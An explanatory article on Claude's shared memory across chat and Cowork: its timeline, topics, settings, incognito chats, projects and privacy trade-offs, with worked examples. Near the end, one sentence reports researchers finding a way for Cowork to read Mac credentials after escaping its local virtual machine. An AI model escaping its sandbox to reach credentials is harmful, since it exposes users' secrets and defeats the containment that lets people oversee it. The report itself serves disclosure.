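# Claude's shared memory across chat and Cowork

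## What changed in August 2026 and what came before it

Claude is an AI assistant developed by Anthropic and available on the web and as desktop and phone apps. Its memory consists of notes about a user that Claude keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. At first, memory worked only in chat, where a user writes messages and Claude answers. On 25 August 2026, Anthropic extended it to Cowork, where Claude carries out multi-step tasks with files, websites and connected services. What Claude saves in one mode is now available in the other, and users can read, edit or delete the notes.

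### Why a new conversation starts blank

Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should follow. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Ordinary conversations don't change them. If a user tells Claude on Monday that a deadline has moved, the model's parameters are still the same on Tuesday.

Users don't notice this within one conversation, because the app resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. These messages have to fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, along with attached files, standing instructions and whatever Claude has fetched from websites or other services. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the Sonnet 4.6 model of February 2026 had a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words), then in beta. Since November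 2025, Claude has also condensed the early part of a long chat as it nears the limit. Neither a large window nor condensing helps with a new conversation, which starts without the text of the old one.

Axios, in *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), compared chatbots without memory to "brilliant interns" who forget everything when the meeting is over. The comparison gets the effect right but the cause slightly wrong, because the model never stored the conversation in the first place. A memory feature therefore relies on software outside the model to keep some text about the user, which can enter the context window of a later conversation.

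### Chat, Cowork, projects and sessions

Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* describes chat as a conversation that the user steers turn by turn, and Cowork as delegation, where the user describes a goal and comes back to a finished result. A chat user might ask how to phrase one clause of a contract, while a Cowork user might hand over a folder of contracts and ask for a tracker of renewals with the risks flagged, a job listed in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. In Cowork, Claude then plans the work, splits it into smaller tasks, runs code and delivers files.

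By Anthropic's count in July 2026, more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development, and roughly half of all use was business operations and content creation. Such work depends heavily on who will read the result and what format they expect, so the lack of a general memory was a nuisance there.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a project as a workspace that groups related work with its own files, instructions and memory. Project memory is kept for that one workspace, but how strictly it is separated from general memory has changed since August.

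A Cowork session runs either in the cloud or locally on the user's computer, and it stays where it started. Cloud sessions run on Anthropic's servers, isolated from the user's computer, and continue when the user closes the laptop. Local sessions may end if the app closes or the computer goes to sleep. Only cloud sessions use the shared memory, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

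Whether a session has access to memory depends on where the work runs, regardless of where the files are stored. A cloud session can work on files on the user's computer through the desktop app, as long as the app is open and connected, and it still has access to memory when it does.

### The announcement of 25 August 2026

Anthropic announced the change in a post titled *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The post's first example is an update for a manager. If a user has told Claude in chat who the manager is and how she likes her updates written, Cowork can now use both facts when the user asks it to draft one. Before the change, a Cowork task outside a project started without those facts, and the user had to explain them again.

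In another example, a user plans a conference agenda in chat, and Cowork then builds the budget using the headcount, city and speakers from that chat. Similarly, a team explains once in chat how it defines its metrics, and Claude uses those definitions in every later quarterly review deck. These examples illustrate the feature's intended use, and Anthropic's post gives no figures for how often Claude picks up the right detail.

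A cloud session can use what Claude saved from the user's chats, and what comes up in the session is available in chat afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, does not share this memory. The Next Web, in *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, reports that ZDNET journalist David Gewirtz asked about Claude Code and was told that the update was about Cowork and chat.

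Anthropic also says that Claude adds to memory during a conversation, so a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September doesn't need to add "remember this".

The saved notes appear under Topics in Settings > Memory as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. In Anthropic's example, a user corrects the company's old name in one topic, and the correction carries over to every later conversation. By 22 November, some accounts had a newer layout with the list under Settings > Your Claude, according to Anthropic's Help Center article *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

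The sensitive-topics setting is off by default, so Claude does not store information about subjects such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. Turning it on affects only what Claude saves from then on, and Claude shows a notice each time it saves this kind of information. Claude does not store a few kinds of information even when the setting is on, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

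In August 2026 Anthropic offered Free, Pro and Max plans to individuals and Team and Enterprise plans to organisations. By November there was also an Ultra plan for individuals. On 25 August memory was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users on the web, desktop and phones, though phone users needed the latest version of the app. In Team and Enterprise accounts, an administrator controlled whether memory was available, and each user then had to turn it on. Cowork requires a paid plan, so Free users got the topics and the sensitive-topics switch but not the memory shared with Cowork.

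### How Claude's memory developed

Anthropic took about a year to go from a search function to a shared memory. Most of the dates below come from its release notes, but the date for memory in Cowork projects comes from Age of Product's *Claude Ecosystem Quick Reference Card* (2026), a handout for an online course on Cowork.

| Date | Change | Who had it first |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Chat search | Max, Team and Enterprise |
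| 11 and 18 September 2025 | Memory, as a summary of past chats | Team, then Enterprise |
| 23 October 2025 | The same memory for individual subscribers | Max, then Pro over two weeks |
| 12 January 2026 | Cowork, on Mac computers only | Max, then Pro on 16 January |
| 2 March 2026 | Memory for free users | Free |
| March 2026 | Memory inside Cowork projects | Paid plans |
| 7 July 2026 | Cowork in the cloud, on web and phones | Max |
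| 10 July 2026 | Separate entries in place of the daily summary | No plan named |
| 25 August 2026 | One memory for chat and cloud sessions; sensitive-topics setting | Free, Pro and Max by default, without Cowork on Free |
| 16 September 2026 | Merger of chat and Cowork | Pro and Max |

Chat search finds passages in old conversations when the user asks for them. Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan told BGR that the feature was not persistent memory and that Claude would not build a profile of the user (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*).

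A month later, Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced a standing summary of what Claude had learned from past chats, which users could view and edit. Claude rebuilt it every 24 hours, hence the name daily summary. Each project had its own memory, so that planning for a product launch, for example, would not mix with client work. Anthropic also introduced incognito chats, which stay out of the user's history and add nothing to memory.

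Cowork launched without memory across sessions, which Anthropic's product page at first listed among the missing features, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic adds Projects to Claude Cowork Desktop*. In March, Projects let Claude carry context from one task to the next within the same project. In the spring of 2026, a paying user therefore had a general memory in chat, a separate one in each Cowork project, and none in a standalone Cowork task.

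The move to the cloud in July probably made the shared memory possible. Cloud sessions are stored in the user's Claude account, as chats are. In the spring, Cowork kept its conversation history on the user's machine, as VPN Central noted. That would explain why the August change covers only cloud sessions, although Anthropic doesn't give this reason in its announcement.

### What was already in place before August

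Anthropic wrote in its August post that "Claude now adds topics to memory as you chat", which suggests that saving during conversations began on 25 August. The Next Web singled this out as the change to notice, and SiliconANGLE, in *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), also described it as part of that day's update.

Anthropic's own release notes date this change to 10 July, more than six weeks earlier. According to the July note, individual entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations replaced the daily summary. The 25 August note covers Cowork, topics and the sensitive-topics setting, but doesn't mention when Claude saves.

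The topics weren't entirely new either. Engadget reported in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, published on the day of the announcement, that users had been able to see Claude's memories by topic and edit them in the settings for some weeks. Users could already inspect and correct memory through the daily summary in 2025. So the new features on 25 August were the sharing with Cowork and the sensitive-topics setting.

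Some users may still have first seen the new entries in August, because Anthropic moved accounts over gradually. In the 31 August version of its Help Center page on memory, Anthropic said that users migrated from the old system could export their old memory until 9 September and paste back anything Claude seemed to have lost. As late as 22 November, Anthropic wrote that a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still had the daily summary, without memory in Cowork.

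For before-and-after comparisons of the feature, 25 August is a sensible dividing line in Cowork but a poor one in chat, because the way Claude saves memories in chat may have changed for a given account at any time from 10 July on.

On 4 September, Anthropic's release notes for 25 August still included a sentence stating that memory was on by default for Free, Pro and Max and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. By 12 November, Anthropic had removed that sentence, and the defaults for some new organisations had also changed.

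### The merger of chat and Cowork

On 16 September 2026, three weeks after joining the two memories, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that chat and Cowork were becoming a single product. In the merged version, a user can ask a quick question or hand over a report or a spreadsheet in any conversation, without choosing a mode first. Existing chats, Cowork tasks and projects carry over.

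*Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) describes the merger as part of a wider push among AI companies to build one app for everything, so that users don't have to move context between tools by hand. Shared memory is an obvious part of such an app. The merger also affects memory by removing the option to run new tasks locally. On accounts with the merged version, new tasks run in the cloud and can use memory unless the user or the organisation has turned it off. On Pro, Max and Ultra, the only local sessions left are tasks that users started before 6 October.

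The rollout was unfinished at the start of December. It began with Pro and Max, and Nolan reported that Team and Free would follow. Anthropic made the merged version generally available to Enterprise customers on 23 October, as announced in *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). By 13 November, Anthropic's Help Center also had a guide for Team account owners, *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*. As of 24 November, Anthropic described the Team version as a beta. In both Team and Enterprise accounts, the merged version appears only if the "Chat and Cowork unified" setting is on.

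Some individual subscribers were still waiting for the merged version more than two months after the announcement. Anthropic's November help pages describe it as "rolling out" to Pro, Max and Ultra, and don't list Free. On 2 December, Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* still said that users would find Cowork next to Chat until the merged version reached them. If an account's message box offers "Chat" and "Cowork" as options, the account doesn't have the merged version yet.

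## How Claude saves a fact and uses it later

Claude's memory carries text from one conversation to another. During a conversation, Claude writes something worth keeping into a topic. In a later chat or cloud session, text from memory enters the context window, and the model uses it like any other text there. None of this changes the model's weights.

Suppose an employee of a small charity is preparing its annual report. In a chat about the wording of the introduction, she mentions that the deadline has moved from 31 August to 18 September. The next day she asks Cowork for a production schedule and tells it that printing can cost at most £4,000. A week later she asks in a new chat whether there is money for 200 extra copies.

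| What she does | What Claude reads | What Claude writes | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the new deadline in chat | Her message | A topic such as "Annual report" with the line "Due 18 September" | Documented: saving during the chat. Inferred: the topic's name and wording |
| Asks Cowork for a schedule in a cloud session | Her request, her files and the September deadline | The schedule, as a separate file | Documented: the task can use what Claude saved in chat. Inferred: the deadline arrives as text from that topic |
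| Gives the printing limit during the task | Her message | A line such as "Printing: at most £4,000" | Documented: what comes up in Cowork carries back to chat. Inferred: Claude picks this figure and adds it to the same topic |
| Asks about extra copies in a new chat | Her question and the printing limit | Perhaps nothing | Documented: the chat can use what Claude saved in Cowork. Inferred: Claude applies the limit without a reminder |

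The schedule isn't part of memory. If the deadline moves again, to October, Claude can update the topic, but the schedule it made earlier will still show September until someone asks for a new one.

### What Claude chooses to save

Anthropic's list of the everyday context that Claude remembers includes the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, how they like to communicate, their technical preferences, and the details of ongoing work. A moved deadline clearly belongs on the list. The list is less helpful for borderline remarks, such as the employee saying that the deadline "might slip to September".

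More exact rules are probably in the system prompt, the text that an app places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that it doesn't publish.

The prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates from 24 July, two weeks after separate entries replaced the daily summary. It mentions memory only among the settings Claude can recommend to users, and contains no instructions on when to save something, what to leave out or how to word an entry.

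Those instructions are probably in another part of the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules that weren't in its published prompt. When he asked where they came from, the model answered that more blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, including "memory system notes". A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but these blocks are likely real because the model had just described an unpublished rule in detail. Willison also notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Cowork.

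Users can't look up whether Claude will keep a particular remark, but they can tell it to "remember this". Anthropic warns that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack and has its own memory, may not keep something a person said in passing, and advises people to ask explicitly. Asking explicitly seems sensible in chat and Cowork too, at least for a date that other people's work depends on.

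### How a saved fact reaches the next conversation

Anthropic promises that a new entry will be available in the next conversation, but doesn't say whether it also reaches one that is already open. If the employee started the schedule in Cowork before she mentioned the new deadline in chat, she should give Cowork the date directly.

Anthropic also doesn't explain how much of memory enters the context window. The app could load every topic into every conversation, or it could give the model a list of topics and let it open the ones it needs. The daily summary worked the first way, since Claude received the whole summary in every new conversation outside a project. Loading everything is simple, but it takes up space in the window with text that is mostly irrelevant to the request.

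There are some hints that Claude now reads selectively. Anthropic's July release note describes Claude reading entries during conversations as well as updating them. About seven weeks before separate entries launched, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic plans Claude memory update with new Memory Files* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to split Claude's notes into several documents, organised by topic, project or context. Times of AI quoted the unreleased option's description, in which Claude writes notes during a chat and "reads when they're relevant". Anthropic may have changed the design before release, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

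If Claude does read selectively, it can miss the September deadline either because it never saved it or because it didn't open the topic containing it when making the schedule. The user can check which happened by looking under Topics. If the deadline is missing, she needs to ask Claude to save it. If it's there, she can mention the annual report by name in her request, which should make it easier for Claude to find the topic.

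### The daily summary compared with topics

Claude produced the daily summary by summarising the user's chats and combining the results into one text. If the employee had mentioned the September deadline on Monday morning, a new chat that afternoon might not have had it yet. Cowork wouldn't have had it even on Tuesday, because the summary worked only in chat.

| | Daily summary | Topics |
|---|---|---|
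| A remark in passing | Enters memory within 24 hours | Can enter memory during the conversation |
| An explicit request to remember something | Applies to the next conversation | Applies to the next conversation |
| What the user can read | One text about all chats outside projects | A list of short files |
| After the user deletes the original chat | The summary drops the information within 24 hours | The entry stays until someone deletes it |

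Saving is now faster only for remarks that the user never asked Claude to keep. Under the old design, users could already tell Claude in chat to remember something, and Anthropic says these edits applied to the next conversation without waiting for the daily update. According to unofficial notes by Sahil Chachra, Claude stored these edits separately, up to 30 of them with at most 500 characters each.

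Separate files make each topic easier to check. The employee can open "Annual report" and see whether the date is right without reading about everything else she has discussed with Claude. A single summary let her read all of it in one go, although the wording might change with the next rebuild. The same fact can also end up in two files. If the deadline is in both "Annual report" and "Plans for September", correcting one might leave the old date in the other.

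The Next Web objected that saving during the chat removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. That is a fair point, but the loss of easy deletion matters more. The old summary was derived from the chats, so a user who regretted a conversation could delete it, and the summary would update within a day. A topic remains after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user now has to find and delete the entry as well.

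This independence also means that a mistake in a topic probably stays until Claude or the user changes it. With the daily summary, each rebuild gave Claude another chance to get a fact right or wrong.

Users may not notice that Claude has saved something they might want to reconsider. Anthropic's help pages describe a notice for sensitive topics but don't mention one for ordinary entries. A user can still keep a conversation out of memory by opening an incognito chat or turning memory off, but she has to decide to do so before her first message. Faster saving is well worth this drawback when she mentions a deadline, but the old delay was more useful for an irritated remark about a colleague.

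### Memory and chat search

Chat search can find the September deadline even if Claude never saved it. The feature uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that match a query and adds them to the context window before the model answers. Here, the documents are the user's old chats. Anthropic doesn't say how the feature matches passages to queries. Many RAG systems compare numerical representations of meaning, so a search for "due date" can find a passage about a "deadline".

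In September 2025, when chat search was new, Willison asked Claude to list its tools. He reports in *Claude Memory* that two of them retrieved past chats. One searched past conversations for relevant content, and the other fetched recent chats by date. The model uses such a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which the software then carries out. Willison liked that these calls were visible, because he could see when and how Claude was accessing earlier conversations.

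Searches still appear as tool calls, and Claude adds citations that link to the original chats. It's harder to tell when Claude has used memory. The app shows a crossed-out icon on chats with memory turned off and no icon when memory is on, and Anthropic doesn't describe any display of the topics Claude has used. If Claude mentions the printing limit without a search, the figure may well come from memory, but the user can't tell from the answer alone.

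The two features also return different kinds of text. A search for the report's deadline might return a passage from June that gives 31 August and a later one that gives 18 September, and Claude then has to work out which is current. A well-kept topic contains only the newer date, but it is Claude's version of what the user said. If she said "probably 18 September" and Claude wrote "Due 18 September", only the old chat still records her doubt. Chat search is therefore the better way to check what someone said.

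Retrieved passages also take up space in the context window. In *LLMs have no memory*, Kavi describes bringing an old session into a new one as joining two noisy context windows into a bigger, noisier one. A short topic should add less length and noise than long passages from a chat about several things.

Unlike memory, chat search requires a paid plan. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) points out that each feature has its own setting, so anyone who wants to limit what past information Claude can use should check both.

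### The memory Anthropic offers to developers

Anthropic has published much more about the memory in Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build their own agents on Claude. An agent is a program in which the model uses tools to work through a task. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session starts with a fresh context and that the developer can attach a memory store to the session. A store is a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the session's sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

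The agent reads and changes these documents with the same tools it uses for other files. The software adds a note to the system prompt that lists each store's name, location and description, whether the agent may write to it, and any instructions from the developer. The agent uses this note to find and open the files it needs. If the charity built such an agent, the September deadline might be in a file called "deadlines.md" in a store named "Annual report", which the agent would find under "/mnt/memory/annual-report/".

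Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains this design. Anthropic found that agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already have. It also says that with memory in files, its latest models save better-organised notes and are more discerning about what to remember, but it gives no figures. A separate memory tool, for developers who store the files on their own systems, works similarly. Anthropic says that with this tool, Claude checks its memory folder before starting a task and reads files as needed, which keeps the context window free for the task.

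Topics look similar, since they are also text files that Claude updates as it works. But Anthropic hasn't said that the consumer product runs on the same software, so the developer documentation is only a guide to how topics might work.

With Managed Agents, a developer can see which files the agent opened, because every read and write appears in the session's record of events. If the agent wrote a schedule with the old August date, the developer could check whether it had opened the file with the new date. Users of chat and Cowork have no documented way to do this.

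The size limits are also public. A session can have up to 8 stores, and each store can hold 10,000 memories. When a store is full, the agent can't add new memories but can still read and edit existing ones. For the consumer product, Anthropic says only that the files are short. It doesn't give a maximum length or number of topics, or explain what Claude does when it runs out of room. Chachra's figures for the old design may no longer apply.

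Managed Agents also has a safeguard for when two programs change the same memory at once. Suppose one program reads "Due 31 August", and another changes the date to 18 September before the first saves its own edit. The first program's edit would then overwrite the new date. To prevent this, a developer can send the edit with a fingerprint computed from the text the program originally read. If the stored text no longer matches the fingerprint, the edit fails and the program has to read the memory again.

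Every change also creates a new version. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days, and keeps recent versions of an existing memory for longer, so a developer can find out which session changed August to September and when. Anthropic's help pages for chat and Cowork don't describe a version history for topics, or what happens when a chat and a cloud session try to change the same topic at once.

Fingerprints don't help when two files contradict each other. For that, Managed Agents has a process called dreaming, which consolidates scattered memories into a new store and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic doesn't say whether a similar process consolidates topics, or which date Claude should use if one topic lists August and another lists September. According to Chachra, the old design gave facts the user had explicitly corrected priority over those Claude had extracted itself, but Anthropic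 hasn't published such a rule for topics.

The software must at least record when an entry last changed, because in organisations that set their own retention period for chats and use the merged version of chat and Cowork, Anthropic deletes entries that have not been updated within that period. It is unknown whether Claude sees these dates when it reads a topic. A user can avoid relying on them by putting the date into the fact itself, for example by asking Claude to remember that "as of 3 September, the annual report is due on 18 September".

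## Choosing which conversations and tasks use memory

A user on a Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plan who never opens the settings has memory on in every chat and cloud session. The alternatives are to pause it for the whole account, turn it off for one conversation, open an incognito chat, or move the work into a project with its own memory. Chat search has a separate switch. As of 22 November 2026, the choices worked like this:

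| Choice | Memory and old chats Claude can read | What Claude can save to memory | What Anthropic still stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | General memory, and old chats through chat search | New and updated topics | The chats and the topics |
| Memory paused | Old chats through chat search | Nothing | The chats and the existing topics |
| Memory paused and chat search off | Neither | Nothing | The chats and the existing topics |
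| Memory off for one chat or task | Neither | Nothing | The chat, which Claude can find later through chat search |
| Incognito chat | Neither | Nothing | The chat, for at least 30 days, but outside the user's history |
| Project with "Use account memory" off | That project's memory and chats | Entries in that project's memory | The chats and the project's memory |

None of these settings stops Claude from reading attached files, connected folders or connected services such as email. While working on a task, Claude can still find a fact in the user's inbox that isn't in memory.

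### Pausing memory and switching off chat search

To pause memory, a user switches off "Generate memory from chats" in the memory settings and chooses "Pause memory". The other option, "Reset memory", permanently deletes everything in memory. During a pause, Claude keeps its existing entries but doesn't use them or add to them. According to Anthropic, conversations from that period aren't added to memory afterwards. Anthropic describes deleting individual memories as possible only while memory is on, so a user who wants to remove particular entries would need to do so before pausing.

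On a paid plan, pausing memory doesn't stop Claude from finding the same facts in old chats. The user also has to switch off "Search and reference chats" in the same part of the settings. Free users don't have chat search, so they only need to pause memory.

Turning memory off for a single chat also stops Claude from searching past chats in that conversation. If someone instead pauses memory but leaves chat search on, Claude can still search past chats, so the conversation can be less isolated than one with memory turned off individually. The single-chat option disappears from the menu when memory is off for the whole account.

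### Turning memory off for one conversation

The switch for a single conversation is in the "+" menu of the message box, under "Memory". The user can change it only before sending the first message. In a project, turning it off blocks both the project's memory and the general memory.

This option is newer than the shared memory. It wasn't in Anthropic's instructions at the end of August, when an incognito chat was the main way to keep one conversation out of memory.

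When memory is off in a chat, Claude can't search other chats from it, but Claude can still find that chat from others because it stays in the user's history. This is convenient for someone who wants an unbiased second opinion on a draft and may need to refer to that opinion again. To keep a secret out of other chats, the user would also need to switch off chat search.

### Incognito chats

A user opens an incognito chat by clicking the ghost icon in a new chat outside a project. Claude doesn't use or add to memory there, and can't find the conversation in later searches. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* also says the company doesn't use these chats for training. Personal preferences and custom styles still apply, so if a user's preferences include a client's name, Claude can read it in an incognito chat too.

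A user can't reopen an incognito chat after closing it or convert it into an ordinary one. In the merged version of chat and Cowork, Claude also can't create files or run code in an incognito chat, so these chats suit a question or a short letter much better than a spreadsheet.

Other people can sometimes see incognito chats. Anthropic keeps these chats for 30 days by default, and an Enterprise customer can set a longer period. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can obtain them through data exports. In 2025 Anthropic recommended incognito chats for "confidential strategy discussions", which is reasonable for keeping a discussion out of memory but not for keeping it from an employer.

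Anthropic may keep conversations for longer if its automatic safety checks flag a possible violation of its usage policy. According to a guide by the privacy company DeleteMe, it can keep the flagged messages and answers for up to two years, and the scores from those checks for up to seven years.

### Projects with their own memory

At the end of August, each project had its own memory, separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. On 11 September, the blogger Vonk's *One memory for chat and Cowork* (2026) still described it that way. By 22 November, Anthropic had changed the default. Claude now uses a project's memory together with the general memory. When memory is on, it can also bring what it learned in a project into chats outside that project. It still doesn't read one project's memory while working in another.

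To restore the old separation, the user opens the project's page and turns off "Use account memory" under Memory. Anthropic says this keeps the project's memory "fully separate", which should mean ordinary chats can't read it. Anthropic doesn't say whether projects from before the change stayed separate, so anyone who set one up in the summer to keep two clients apart should check the setting.

Chat search was already separated by project. From a chat outside a project, Claude can search other chats outside projects, and from within a project it can search only that project's conversations.

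Some Cowork projects are stored on the user's computer, each with its own memory, according to Anthropic's documentation for the desktop app. A user can link a project from the Claude website to one of these local projects, which lets Cowork use the website project's knowledge without merging the two. Archiving a local project deletes its memory but not the user's files, so archiving isn't a safe way to set a client's context aside until next year.

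### No setting for chat alone

No account-wide setting lets users keep memory on in chat but off in Cowork. TechRepublic pointed out this gap three days after the August announcement, and Anthropic hasn't added such a setting since. Users can instead turn off memory for each Cowork task before starting it, but they have to remember to do so every time.

The merger of chat and Cowork makes a chat-only switch less likely. Any conversation can now turn into a task, so it's hard to say what the switch would apply to. A project with account memory off is more practical for regular work, because the separation applies automatically to every conversation in it. For people who want to keep work and home apart, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* suggests using two accounts.

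The main reason to have one memory is that people get tired of explaining the same things. Before August, Vonk had to tell Cowork which two brands to keep apart and how Dutch texts differ in rhythm from English ones, even though he had already told Claude in chat. A single memory also lets users correct a mistake once, instead of in two places, one of which they would probably forget.

The objection is that people say things in chat that they wouldn't put in a briefing. A complaint about a client might be harmless in chat, but Cowork could use it when preparing that client's proposal. Vonk worries that what a user says once now ends up in work the user never reads. The Next Web similarly argues that a system that can act and also has months of context about its user is a bigger risk than a system with only one of these.

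An all-or-nothing choice about memory seems wrong, because the risk depends mostly on who will see the result. In chat, the user reads the answer first and can ignore a misplaced detail, but when a Cowork task produces a report or an email, that detail can reach someone else if the user only skims the draft. Memory is therefore most useful for stable preferences such as format and tone, and least suitable for facts about third parties.

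Vonk also found that when he explained a task again, he often noticed he hadn't thought something through. With his own memory files, he worked faster but checked less often whether the files were still right. That's one person's experience, but it is a good reason to keep writing a short brief for important tasks, even when Claude already has the background.

### Which Claude products share the memory

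Despite the word "everywhere" in its title, Anthropic's August announcement covered only chat and cloud sessions. By late November, the picture across Anthropic's products was as follows:

| Product | Does it use the shared memory? |
|---|---|
| Cowork in the cloud | Yes, in both directions |
| Cowork in a local session | No |
| Claude in Chrome, side panel | Very probably, because the panel opens a Cowork session |
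| Claude Duet | Yes, in both directions |
| Claude Code | Not at launch, and Anthropic hasn't announced a change |
| Claude Tag and Claude Science | No, each has its own memory |

The side panel of the Claude in Chrome browser extension can read the page the user has open. Since new Cowork sessions on individual plans run in the cloud wherever the user starts them, a session in the panel should have access to memory. Anthropic says the switch that turns memory off for a single chat is available on the web, desktop and mobile, but doesn't mention the panel. A user who wants to ask about a confidential page without memory should check the panel for the switch first, or copy the text into a chat on the web and turn memory off there.

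Claude Duet is an app in which Claude proactively helps the user, for example by sending a morning briefing and drafting replies. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 21 October. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* says the app can use the user's existing memory from the first message and keeps everything in one thread. That probably makes it awkward to keep a single topic out of memory, since Anthropic describes the "Memory" switch only for new chats and Cowork tasks. The "Search and reference chats" setting also controls whether Duet can search old conversations.

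Personal Finance, a feature for linking bank accounts to Claude, limits memory automatically. Once Claude has used a linked account in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later. Anthropic began rolling out the feature in the US on 5 November.

### The end of new local sessions on individual plans

Until October 2026, users could run Cowork locally for confidential work and leave memory on for everything else. Vonk did this for his day job, using local sessions with memory off. On 6 October, Anthropic removed the "Only on your computer" option for Pro, Max and Ultra. New tasks on those plans now run in the cloud, and users can't switch back. Tasks already started on the computer stay there, and a banner shows this, but scheduled tasks move to the cloud automatically.

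In November, another Anthropic help article still described a switch between cloud and local execution. That description probably applies to organisations without the merged version. The October rule applies on Pro, Max and Ultra.

The old advice to keep confidential work local is therefore out of date for new Cowork tasks on these plans. Working locally kept the work both out of memory and on the user's computer, but users now have to arrange these protections separately. They can easily keep a task out of memory by turning off "Memory" before it starts, but keeping the work on the computer is harder. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens. Claude can reach only folders the user has connected, and it fetches a copy of each file it needs. Anthropic deletes those copies when the user deletes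 the session, subject to its retention rules.

For new tasks that must run on the user's computer, Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app, which keeps folders and history on that computer. Users can download the data from an existing Cowork task and continue the task in Claude Code. This is a reasonable substitute for people comfortable with a programmer's tool, but inconvenient for others.

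Local sessions were never a complete safeguard, though. The model doesn't run on the user's computer, so any text it reads must be sent elsewhere. The Next Web also reported that in July researchers had found a way for Cowork to read credentials on a Mac after escaping its local virtual machine, the isolated environment meant to contain it. If a contract forbids sending a document to an outside company, neither a local session nor the memory switch prevents that when Claude reads the document.

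### A freelancer with two competing clients

Suppose a freelance copywriter on a Pro plan has the merged version of chat and Cowork. She works for two rival coffee companies, Alder and Birch, and is also in a dispute with her landlord.

She should give each client a project and turn off "Use account memory" in both. Claude can then remember Alder's product names and launch dates within Alder's project without using them anywhere else. But neither project can use her general memory, which includes her preferred spelling and how she likes drafts laid out. She can put those preferences in "Instructions for Claude", but she should leave out anything about a client because the instructions apply to every conversation.

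Housing isn't among the sensitive subjects that Anthropic lists as excluded by default, so Claude might well save the landlord dispute from an ordinary chat. For one question about a letter, an incognito chat is enough. If the dispute lasts for months, she'll want to return to earlier advice, so a third project with account memory off is better. An ordinary chat with memory off would be worse, because Claude could find it through chat search while helping her with something else.

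Now suppose she leaves "Use account memory" on in both client projects. Claude still doesn't read Alder's project memory while working in Birch's project. But she might plan her month in an ordinary chat and mention that Alder launches a cold brew on 12 January. Claude saves the date in general memory, which it can read in Birch's project. When she later asks for a Birch campaign calendar, Claude suggests launching "before 12 January".

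Here she can tell that Alder's plans influenced Claude from a specific detail that she never supplied in Birch's project. But Claude might propose 5 January without giving a reason, and she couldn't detect that influence from the calendar. So it makes sense to separate the projects before starting work rather than wait for a visible mistake.

If she mistakenly discusses the private matter with her landlord in an ordinary chat and then asks Claude to propose new deadlines to Birch, the draft email might explain that she has a hearing on Thursday. She can delete that sentence if she reads the draft before sending it.

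Too much separation causes milder problems. Claude asks for the same invoice format twice, or repeats a mistake in Birch's project that she has already corrected in Alder's. She can fix either problem in a minute by adding the missing fact.

If a stray detail appears, she should check whether Claude found it somewhere other than memory. A chat search would be visible in the conversation, and a saved fact should appear in her list of topics or in the project's memory. If both clients write to the same email address and she has connected that inbox, Claude may have read the launch date there. In that case, changing memory settings won't help, but she can turn off the email connection in the "+" menu when working for Birch.

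## Deciding whether to store health, beliefs and other sensitive topics

When memory is on, what Claude saves also depends on the subject. It saves everyday facts by default and sensitive ones only if the user has opted in, and it never saves a few others. This is how Anthropic described the three groups on 22 November 2026:

| Group | Anthropic's examples | When Claude saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday context | Role, projects, people and places, working style | By default |
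| Sensitive topics | Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity | After the user turns on "Include sensitive topics in memory" |
| Excluded information | Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status | Never, even if the user asks |

Anthropic's list of sensitive topics ends with "other similar areas", so its scope is vague. Sexual orientation presumably belongs there, but Anthropic doesn't name it. It doesn't name income either, so Claude might save a user's salary as everyday context. The description refers to "your health", while everyday context includes the people in the user's life, so it is unclear whether Claude treats a colleague's illness as sensitive.

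When Anthropic launched memory in 2025, it said it had designed the feature to avoid "sensitive conversations and topics". In August 2026, users gained the choice to let Claude remember them.

### How the setting works

The switch is in the memory settings, but many users will first come across it in a chat. The first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn the setting on. The notice appears only once.

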